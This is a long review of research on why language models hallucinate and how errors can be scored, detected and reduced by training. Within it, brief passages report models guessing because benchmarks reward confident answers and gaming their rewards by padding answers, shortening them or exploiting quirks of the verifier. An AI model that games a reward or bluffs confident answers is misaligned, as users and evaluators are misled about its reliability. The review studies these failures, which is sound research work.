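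Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several standardised exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include its marking rules, which they call an *open rubric*. They also want to change the main benchmarks in this way instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination.

Stating the rule matters because the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, but inventing the weight limit of a lift could kill someone. Without a stated rule, a model can't adjust its caution to the threshold, so it may do well at one threshold and badly at another. Stating the rule lets the same model guess freely in one test and abstain more often in the next. However, as the researchers acknowledge, users seldom state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore learn to follow stated rules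 and still give confident guesses in ordinary conversation.

### The SimpleQA experiment

The *Nature* paper tests whether open rubrics would give developers more reason to adopt a method for reducing hallucination. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using each model's default settings. In their deliberately simple method, a model answered each question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it said "I don't know". Another model, GPT-4.1, marked the results.

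The researchers ran the test with the plain questions and again with the marking rule added. The table gives average scores per question, first without the method and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
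| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it reduced wrong answers. When the rule was stated, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty.

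The researchers used a different method for the test without a penalty. Abstaining makes no sense when the instructions are to guess, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The small gain in that column therefore comes from a second attempt and does not show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

With a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score even when the questions did not mention the rule. Stating the rule also made the models answer more cautiously without the method, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

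The experiment supports the claim that scoring can favour or discourage a remedy. It did not involve training any model under open rubrics, so it does not show whether using them would reduce false answers in products.

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a different argument to reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. In their "formal world", each question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer could in principle calculate. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

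They adapt diagonalisation, the argument Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all the questions. They then define the correct outputs so that the one for question 1 differs from model 1's output, the one for question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question. If the correct output for each question instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument applies to any computable model, whatever its design or training data.

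The proof defines the correct answers so that every model gets some of them wrong. It therefore shows that each model fails in some possible world, not that it fails on questions people ask in this one. Xu and colleagues argue that the result still applies because the formal world is part of the real one. They also give tasks that need more computing time than current models have, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. But they concede that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power. Recalling a birthday is such a problem, so the theorem does not explain errors about Kalai's birthday.

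Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by showing that a single version of the truth can make every model fail. They dispute its practical importance, because infinitely many questions can still make up a very small share of queries. Suppose that half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. Infinitely many questions come after the tenth, but together they make up only one query in 1,024.

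Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data with acceptable answers can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is. The program in their proof memorises answers to short questions and returns a blank for everything else. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They use the program only to show that when a real model fails, the cause lies in its data or its algorithm, not in the diagonal argument. This is compatible with the theorem on once-seen facts, since with enough data few facts would remain unseen.

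"Inevitable" therefore has two meanings. Xu and colleagues mean that every model makes some errors, without indicating how often. Kalai and colleagues' result is about how often models err, and it holds only for calibrated models with limited training text. They argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models before post-training. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

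Whether a model can escape the impossibility theorem by abstaining depends on what counts as a hallucination. Read literally, the definition used by Xu and colleagues includes "I don't know", because it differs from the one correct output. But elsewhere in the paper they grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They limit their claim to models that eventually answer a question from outside their training data, and argue that any such model is wrong in some formal world. This means little in practice, because that formal world need not be the real one. A calculator that gives 11 for 3 + 8, for example, is wrong in a formal world where the sum is different.

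A model can therefore avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining, but abstaining does not let it answer every question correctly. Kalai and colleagues also accept that no model can do that. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. In practice, hallucination is still far from zero. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

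### Objections to the OpenAI account

Some early reactions to the preprint were sceptical. InfoQ's trade press report *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) pointed out that the definition of hallucination is unsettled. In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, the blogger russabbott wrote "I don't buy it" in response to the company's summary.

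A model may invent an answer because it cannot retrieve the fact or because training has rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. The study, which describes itself as complementing their work, not correcting it, compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both, but the honest response differs, so the comparison can help isolate the effect of incentives.

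*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats incentives as one of several causes. It argues that computational limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that benchmark grading adds to it. It also argues that post-training can reward overconfidence, because human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If so, changing the benchmarks would not remove this source of overconfidence.

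The *Nature* paper itself contains reasons to doubt that leaderboards are the main obstacle. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than o4-mini's. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 already uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Companies can also penalise errors in their own training, however public benchmarks score them. Putting much of the blame on benchmarks is convenient for a company that builds models, but the explanation may still be right.

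OpenAI's public claims about the role of evaluation in hallucinations vary in strength. The preprint states that the problem "can only be addressed" by changing how existing benchmarks score answers. The company's blog post, *Why language models hallucinate*, attributes the persistence of hallucinations only "partly" to evaluation. The *Nature* paper concludes that further progress may depend as much on what researchers measure as on what they build. This conclusion is closer to what the evidence supports.

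The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. It classifies every response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. A biography with one wrong date therefore counts as an error, just like one that is false throughout, and a hedged answer such as "I think it was in autumn" fits none of the three categories.

### Small teams and a long review

Theoretical work on hallucination needs few people. Xu and colleagues are three researchers at one school of the National University of Singapore. Suzuki and colleagues are four researchers at different universities in Hong Kong, London, Kunshan and Wuhan. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) has a single author.

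Three OpenAI researchers and one academic, Vempala, wrote the OpenAI paper. Kalai and Vempala, who had published an earlier version of the once-seen-facts theorem together in 2024, conceived the project and developed the theory. Kalai and Ofir Nachum designed the experiment, and Kalai and Edwin Zhang chose the benchmarks to examine. The US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation's investigator programme supported Vempala. Fractional counting would credit OpenAI with three-quarters of the paper, although one of the two people who developed the theory works at a university.

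*Nature* received the manuscript on 1 July 2025, before the preprint appeared on 4 September. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk, which fits the preprint. The researchers queried the four models only in February 2026, so the original submission cannot have included those results. *Nature* accepted the paper on 15 April 2026, after anonymous peer review, and published it online a week later.

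The experiment cost $2,778.56, mostly because the models reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI has published the code, and the SimpleQA questions are also public. A university group could afford to repeat the experiment if the companies still offer the same models.

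## Experiments on detecting errors

Kalai and colleagues used a simple error detector on SimpleQA when they had a model abstain if its two answers disagreed. Several research groups, mostly at universities, build more elaborate detectors that score each answer by how likely it is to be wrong. A product could use the score to withhold an answer, warn the user or look up documents, and developers can also use it as a reward in training.

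Most of these groups report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

### Comparing repeated answers

Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal at the University of Oxford developed *semantic entropy*, a detector that later papers often use as a point of comparison. They described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which *Nature* published in June 2024. It targets confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A model that keeps changing its answer is probably guessing. But a model can also word the same answer differently, as with "Paris"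 and "It's Paris", so the method compares meanings.

The model first answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Another program then checks the answers against each other and puts two in the same group if each logically follows from the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across these groups. If p is a group's share of the answers, then

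semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups. The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model gave its answers, but this simpler one performed about as well. It needs only the text of the answers, so, as *ShED-HD* (2025) points out, it also works on models whose inner workings are hidden.

Suppose that a model names the mother of Afonso II ten times. Seven answers name Dulce, two name Urraca and one names a third woman. The entropy is

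0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats

If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms), and if all ten differed, it would be 2.30 nats. A developer would choose a threshold between these values and distrust answers when the entropy is above it.

This calculation does not use the correct answer. If seven answers named Urraca and two named Dulce, the entropy would still be 0.80. If all ten named Urraca, it would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Semantic entropy therefore cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, for example because it learned a common misconception, as the Oxford researchers themselves said.

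They tested semantic entropy on six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and five sets of questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. Semantic entropy also needs no examples of right and wrong answers to learn from.

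Longer texts need an extra step, because two versions of a biography may cover different facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again did better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

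Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. In one case, a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### Errors that models repeat

How much the blind spot matters depends on how often models repeat their errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Too Consistent to Detect* at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with researchers from the delivery company Meituan. They took a model's most likely answer and drew 15 more at random. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a *self-consistent error*.

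Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors across four models and two sets of questions. On other errors it scored 0.82 to 0.92. These errors are defined as ones with no variation between answers, which is what semantic entropy measures, so the poor result follows almost directly from the definition.

Tan and colleagues counted the errors made by nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors. However, the models date from 2024 and are well behind today's frontier models.

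Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, because ten answers need roughly ten times as much as one. To reduce this, Kossen and other colleagues proposed a method in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) that estimates the entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer. The estimate works even before the model has written anything. The method has the same blind spot as repeated sampling, because it still predicts semantic entropy.

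### Reading a model's internal state

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model calculates a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is wrong. To build one, researchers collect a model's answers, mark each as right or wrong, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Without changing the language model, they then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates wrong answers from right ones.

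*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) gives a short history of the approach. Azaria and Mitchell showed that hidden states can predict whether a model's output is likely to be false. Burns and colleagues found signals of truth without labelled examples, and Li and colleagues used such signals to steer a model as it generated text.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a probe detects errors better when it reads the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Earlier studies usually read the last token of the question or of the answer. For one version of Mistral 7B, the change raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. Hadas Orgad and Yonatan Belinkov work at the Technion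 in Israel, and their co-authors include researchers at Google Research and Apple.

The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and let the probe choose the best answer. Accuracy rose overall, and by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong. Their explanation is that the model's hidden states can indicate the correct answer even when the model keeps writing a wrong one. They present the method as a way to study models, not as a remedy.

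Self-consistent errors are also harder for probes to detect, though less so than for semantic entropy. When Tan and colleagues tested a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions, its AUROC was 0.79 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on other errors.

### Whether probes transfer

A probe is most useful if it also works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, but this is not clear evidence of transfer. The probabilities that the model gives its own words are a rough guide to errors, and they did about as well without a probe. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, for example from trivia to questions about film roles.

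Orgad and colleagues also scored transfer generously. They counted a probe that ranked answers in exactly the wrong order as transferring perfectly, because the signal was present but reversed. That makes sense in a study of what hidden states contain, but a developer with no labelled answers for the new task would not know to reverse the probe's scores. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reported somewhat better transfer. Its probes did better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar tasks but worse on familiar ones.

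Using one model to check another has worked better. Tan and colleagues found that different models seldom make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore gave each answer to a second model and combined a probe on that model with a probe on the original one. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

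*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that a probe that reads one model can detect errors in text written by another, even one from a different company. The size of the model that the probe reads mattered more than whether that model had written the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise reads the hidden states of a separate observer model. Since the observer needs only the text, the method also works on answers from closed models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot see.

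These results complicate the idea that a model's internal state contains a signal that its answer is wrong. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B checked answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The best combination of signals gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden states. The larger model may simply be able to answer more of the questions correctly.

*Grounding Probes* also shows how pooling different tasks can inflate a detector's score. Its probe scored 0.894 when the researchers pooled all the tasks, but 0.859 when they averaged the scores for each task. Hallucinations are more common in some tasks than in others, so a detector can raise its pooled score just by recognising the task.

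### Looking for single neurons

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model involved in hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic and a separate team led by Ferrando published case studies in 2025. Ferrando's team found directions in the hidden states that correspond to knowledge of entities.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons, the units that make up a layer. The six researchers, who include Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun, all work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while a model answered trivia questions. They then trained a probe with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, and called the neurons that still counted towards a prediction of hallucination "H-Neurons". Across six models, the probe used at most 35 neurons in every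 100,000.

In Mistral Small 24B, a probe on the selected neurons classified 81% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 61% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, the probe on the selected neurons did better in five of the six models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 43%, against 51% for the random neurons.

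The Tsinghua team next multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Increasing the activity generally made the models too compliant. They more often accepted a false premise, for example by describing a cat's feathers, and more often dropped a correct answer when the user objected. They also followed more harmful instructions. The team concludes that the neurons are linked to a general tendency to give users what they ask for, and that hallucination is one result. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in models that had not yet gone through post-training, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucination starts in pretraining.

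Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the Tsinghua team's work in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. One of the five researchers is at Trakya University in Turkey, and the other four are at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. They used Gemma 3 4B, which the Tsinghua team had also tested, and a medical version of it. Their probes for Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

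Cavus and colleagues say that some of these results exceed the original ones, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The Tsinghua team reported how much more accurate its probe was than a probe using random neurons, while Cavus and colleagues reported how far the AUROC was above 0.5. Cavus and colleagues also trained a new probe for each set of questions, whereas the Tsinghua team trained its probe only on trivia. The re-test supports the claim that a few neurons can predict errors, but it doesn't show that they do so better than first reported.

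The evidence that these particular neurons are special is weaker. The probe selected 22 neurons in Gemma, and 19 of them were closely correlated with neurons it did not select. When several neurons carry similar information, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Retraining the probe on resampled data often produced a different selection, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

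The evidence that the neurons cause errors is weaker still. Switching off nine of them lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues treat the difference as confirmation of a causal effect, but switching off neurons that cause hallucinations should raise accuracy. The study marked refusals as wrong, so accuracy may have fallen because the model declined more questions.

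### Toolkits and uncertainty in the weights

Some groups release their methods as software. LM-Polygraph, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is a toolkit for estimating the uncertainty of language models. Another library, laplace, works with neural networks in general. It is named after the Laplace approximation, a statistical method for estimating how uncertain a network's weights are, the weights being the numbers that training adjusts.

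Training ends with one set of weights, but slightly different weights might fit the data almost as well. If those alternatives give very different predictions, the original prediction is uncertain. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the weights could plausibly move in each direction. The full calculation is impossible for a large network, so *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) limits it to the few directions in which changing the weights worsens the fit most. Wouter Edeling works at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, and Peter Coveney at University College London.

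For each direction they keep, the variance of the weights is

variance = 1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²)

Here λ (lambda) measures how sharply the fit worsens in that direction, and σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data. The term β (beta) sets how much weight the data get. In the standard method, β grows with the number of training examples, so a large dataset makes the variance very small and the predictions overconfident. Edeling and Coveney instead use a β that does not grow with the size of the dataset.

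They tested this first on networks that predict numbers, where calibration means that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. On a simple curve with 50 data points, their version needed 2 directions to reach this target and the standard one needed 31. With 1,000 points, they needed 2 and 43. On a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, their version needed 3 directions, while the standard one covered only about 60% of the measurements even with 50 directions. The researchers kept adding directions until the intervals covered 90% of a held-out data set, so coverage of that set does not show how the intervals would perform on new data.

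The researchers' most chatbot-like test used a network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecular formulas one symbol at a time. Normally, 8,692 of 10,000 formulas were valid. Varying the weights in one direction with their method reduced this to 6,863, and varying them in three directions reduced it to 4,435. The standard method barely changed the number. This experiment measured how sensitive the network's output is to its weights, not whether the method can pick out bad formulas.

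Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, notes that nobody has yet shown the method detecting hallucinations in a chatbot. He is a science writer who has co-authored other work with Coveney, so he has no obvious reason to understate what the method can do. Even a small language model such as Llama 3.1 8B has about 5,000 times as many weights as the molecule network. Edeling and Coveney suggest testing the method on fine-tuned language models next.

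### Wrong labels and misleading comparisons

All these tests depend on *labels*, the records of which answers are wrong. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model or a simple text-matching program instead. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of mistakes in the labels. All five researchers work at Amazon, and one, Leman Akoglu, is also at Carnegie Mellon University.

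TRIVIA+ is a benchmark of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied documents, the longest of which has 94,000 characters. An answer counts as a hallucination if the document contradicts it or does not support it, so the benchmark tests faithfulness to the document rather than factual accuracy. Trained annotators judged the answers sentence by sentence. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. In the second, three people labelled each answer. Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time.

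Chen and colleagues then scored the same detectors against the human labels and against labels from a commercial language model, about a quarter of which were wrong. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | F1 with human labels | F1 with a language model's labels |
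|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, shown a few examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Language model as judge, with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to detect hallucinations | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The four detectors performed almost equally when measured against the human labels, but the two judges appeared far better than the other two when measured against a language model's labels. This is probably because the judges make many of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels, and the test counts their agreement as success. Labels with random mistakes made every detector look worse than it was.

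Mistakes in training data mattered less, lowering the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The results show no clear difference between realistic and random mistakes, although the paper's introduction states that realistic ones do much more harm.

Detection scores also depend on how researchers obtain the hallucinations. An older benchmark, HaluEval, contains errors that a model was told to make. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.996 on HaluEval but less than 0.7 on the natural errors in TRIVIA+ and another benchmark, RAGTruth. The best transfer result in *Grounding Probes*, an AUROC of 0.943, was on HaluEval questions, and transfer to dialogue and summaries was weaker. Errors are also harder to detect with long documents. On TRIVIA+, a language model judging without examples scored 0.712 for documents under 1,000 characters and 0.621 for those over 5,000.

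Many of the other detection studies also used automatic labels. Tan and colleagues had a language model mark the answers, and Cavus and colleagues searched each response for the expected text. Short trivia answers are easier to mark than claims about a long document, so the automatic labels for them are probably more accurate than those for TRIVIA+. The risk from inaccurate labels is greatest when both the detector and the marker are language models.

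### Teams, models and venues

The main studies come from small teams, and several of them combine university and company researchers.

| Study | Institutions | Authors | Models studied | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | University of Oxford | 4 | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral, GPT-4 | *Nature*, 2024 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Technion, Google Research, Apple | 7 | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | ICLR 2025 |
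| Tan and colleagues | Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university, Meituan | 11 | Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral 12B | Posted May 2025 |
| Gao and colleagues (*H-Neurons*) | Tsinghua University | 6 | Mistral, Gemma 3, Llama 3 | Preprint, December 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues | Amazon, Carnegie Mellon University | 5 | Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, an unnamed commercial model | ACL 2026 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Trakya University, Great Ormond Street Hospital | 5 | Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | Preprint, September 2026 |
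| Edeling and Coveney | CWI, University of Twente, University College London | 2 | Two small prediction networks, a molecule generator | Preprint, October 2026 |

ICLR is a leading machine-learning conference. The listed affiliations don't show all of the team's links to companies. Orgad did part of her work as an intern at Apple, and her team's funders include Google as well as public research agencies.

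Researchers' choice of method depends partly on their access to the model. Probes need hidden states, which researchers can read in models they download but not in most commercial ones. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, by Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis of Tampere University in Finland, covers 50 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 34 relied only on a model's output, while 16 used its internal state or the probabilities it gave to words. The reviewers think output-only methods were more common probably because the most capable models are closed. Seventeen of the studies used a language model as a judge, so the problem of shared mistakes is common.

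The review left out preprints and methods that check an answer against a supplied document, so the balance in the whole field may differ. Outsiders can test probes only on open models, many of them small, so they cannot tell whether the same signals exist in the closed models that most people use. Companies can examine the hidden states of their own models. However, legal constraints prevented the Amazon team from naming the commercial model in TRIVIA+.

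## Experiments on training models to make fewer errors

Detectors flag errors after a model has written them, but other groups try to prevent errors by changing the model in post-training or giving it documents to answer from. Most recent training experiments use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The researchers' main decision is what to score, because a badly chosen score can train a model to make fewer errors by saying very little.

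### Rewarding true statements

A program can score a mathematics answer by comparing it with a known solution, but a biography has no answer key. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) therefore scored long answers with VeriScore, software that splits a text into separate claims and checks each one against web search results. The original software took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for reinforcement learning, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. Seven of the eight researchers work at Meta.

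In one experiment, researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and trained it to imitate the most accurate ones. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions. Across six sets of test questions, the share of claims that VeriScore marked as unsupported fell from 55.0% to 31.9%.

A model rewarded only for accuracy may learn shortcuts. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The researchers then added a relevance reward, which an answer earns if a language model prefers it to the original model's answer. They also tried a reward for detail, which grows with the number of supported claims. The last column of the table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers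 to the original model's.

| What the reward covers | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
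| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The most accurate model got the lowest ratings from GPT-4o because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. The paper presents a reward with three parts, but its main results come from a version that uses only accuracy and relevance.

No human checked these results, because the researchers estimated that checking would cost about $4 per answer. They used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final evaluation, although with different language models inside it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model adapting to quirks in how VeriScore scores answers, a risk the Meta team acknowledges.

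Chen, Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University used a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). An answer scores 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1.

Before training, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3 32B compared them with the whole answer in one pass. A further penalty kept the trained model close to its original behaviour. When this penalty was too weak, the model learned to write very short answers.

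In long answers by Qwen3 8B, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong or unsupported.

On PopQA, a set of short questions about mostly obscure facts, the model answered 71.2% of questions wrongly before training and 26.8% after. The abstract reports this as 44.4% fewer wrong answers, but that figure is the fall in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 62%. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the instructions required a best guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not lost the facts.

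The average score on ten tests of other abilities also held steady, at 61.6 before training and 62.2 after. This was partly because the researchers stopped training if any of the ten scores fell by more than 10%.

The Washington team also trained Qwen3 8B with VeriScore as the reward. Errors in long answers fell to 40.6% of claims, almost as low as with the binary reward, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The team appears to have left out the relevance reward, which made a difference in Meta's experiments, so the comparison supports the binary reward over VeriScore alone but not over Meta's full method.

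Other researchers vary what the program checks and when. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence, as well as the final answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts in advance. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) argues that most such methods depend on outside knowledge to recognise an error and explain little about how errors arise partway through a chain of reasoning.

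### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence along with its answer. All seven researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to mark forecasts.

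Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states 60% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 for a correct answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100%, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the expected reward is only 0.20. In general, a model that has probability p of being right and states confidence q has an expected reward of p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, and it then equals p², so answers that are more likely to be right have a higher expected reward.

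The second property matters because a model rewarded only for calibration could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and achieve perfect calibration. Adding a reward for correctness closes this loophole with the Brier score but not with every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, for example, if a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, the expected total reward is about −0.23 for giving that answer with 10% confidence, but 0 for giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

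The MIT team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs that might or might not contain the necessary facts. They compared it with the same model trained only for correctness. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 without it. Accuracy was 62.1%, slightly below the 63.0% from correctness-only training. The model also used 249 tokens per answer instead of 92, because it reasoned about its own uncertainty. Without that reasoning, it used 113 tokens and the gap rose to 0.09.

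On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, much smaller than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The method leaves the number of wrong answers roughly unchanged, and mainly helps a user or program decide which answers to trust.

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold and a matching penalty with each question, but they did not train a model this way. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems with a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt. All six authors work at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and two also list a university.

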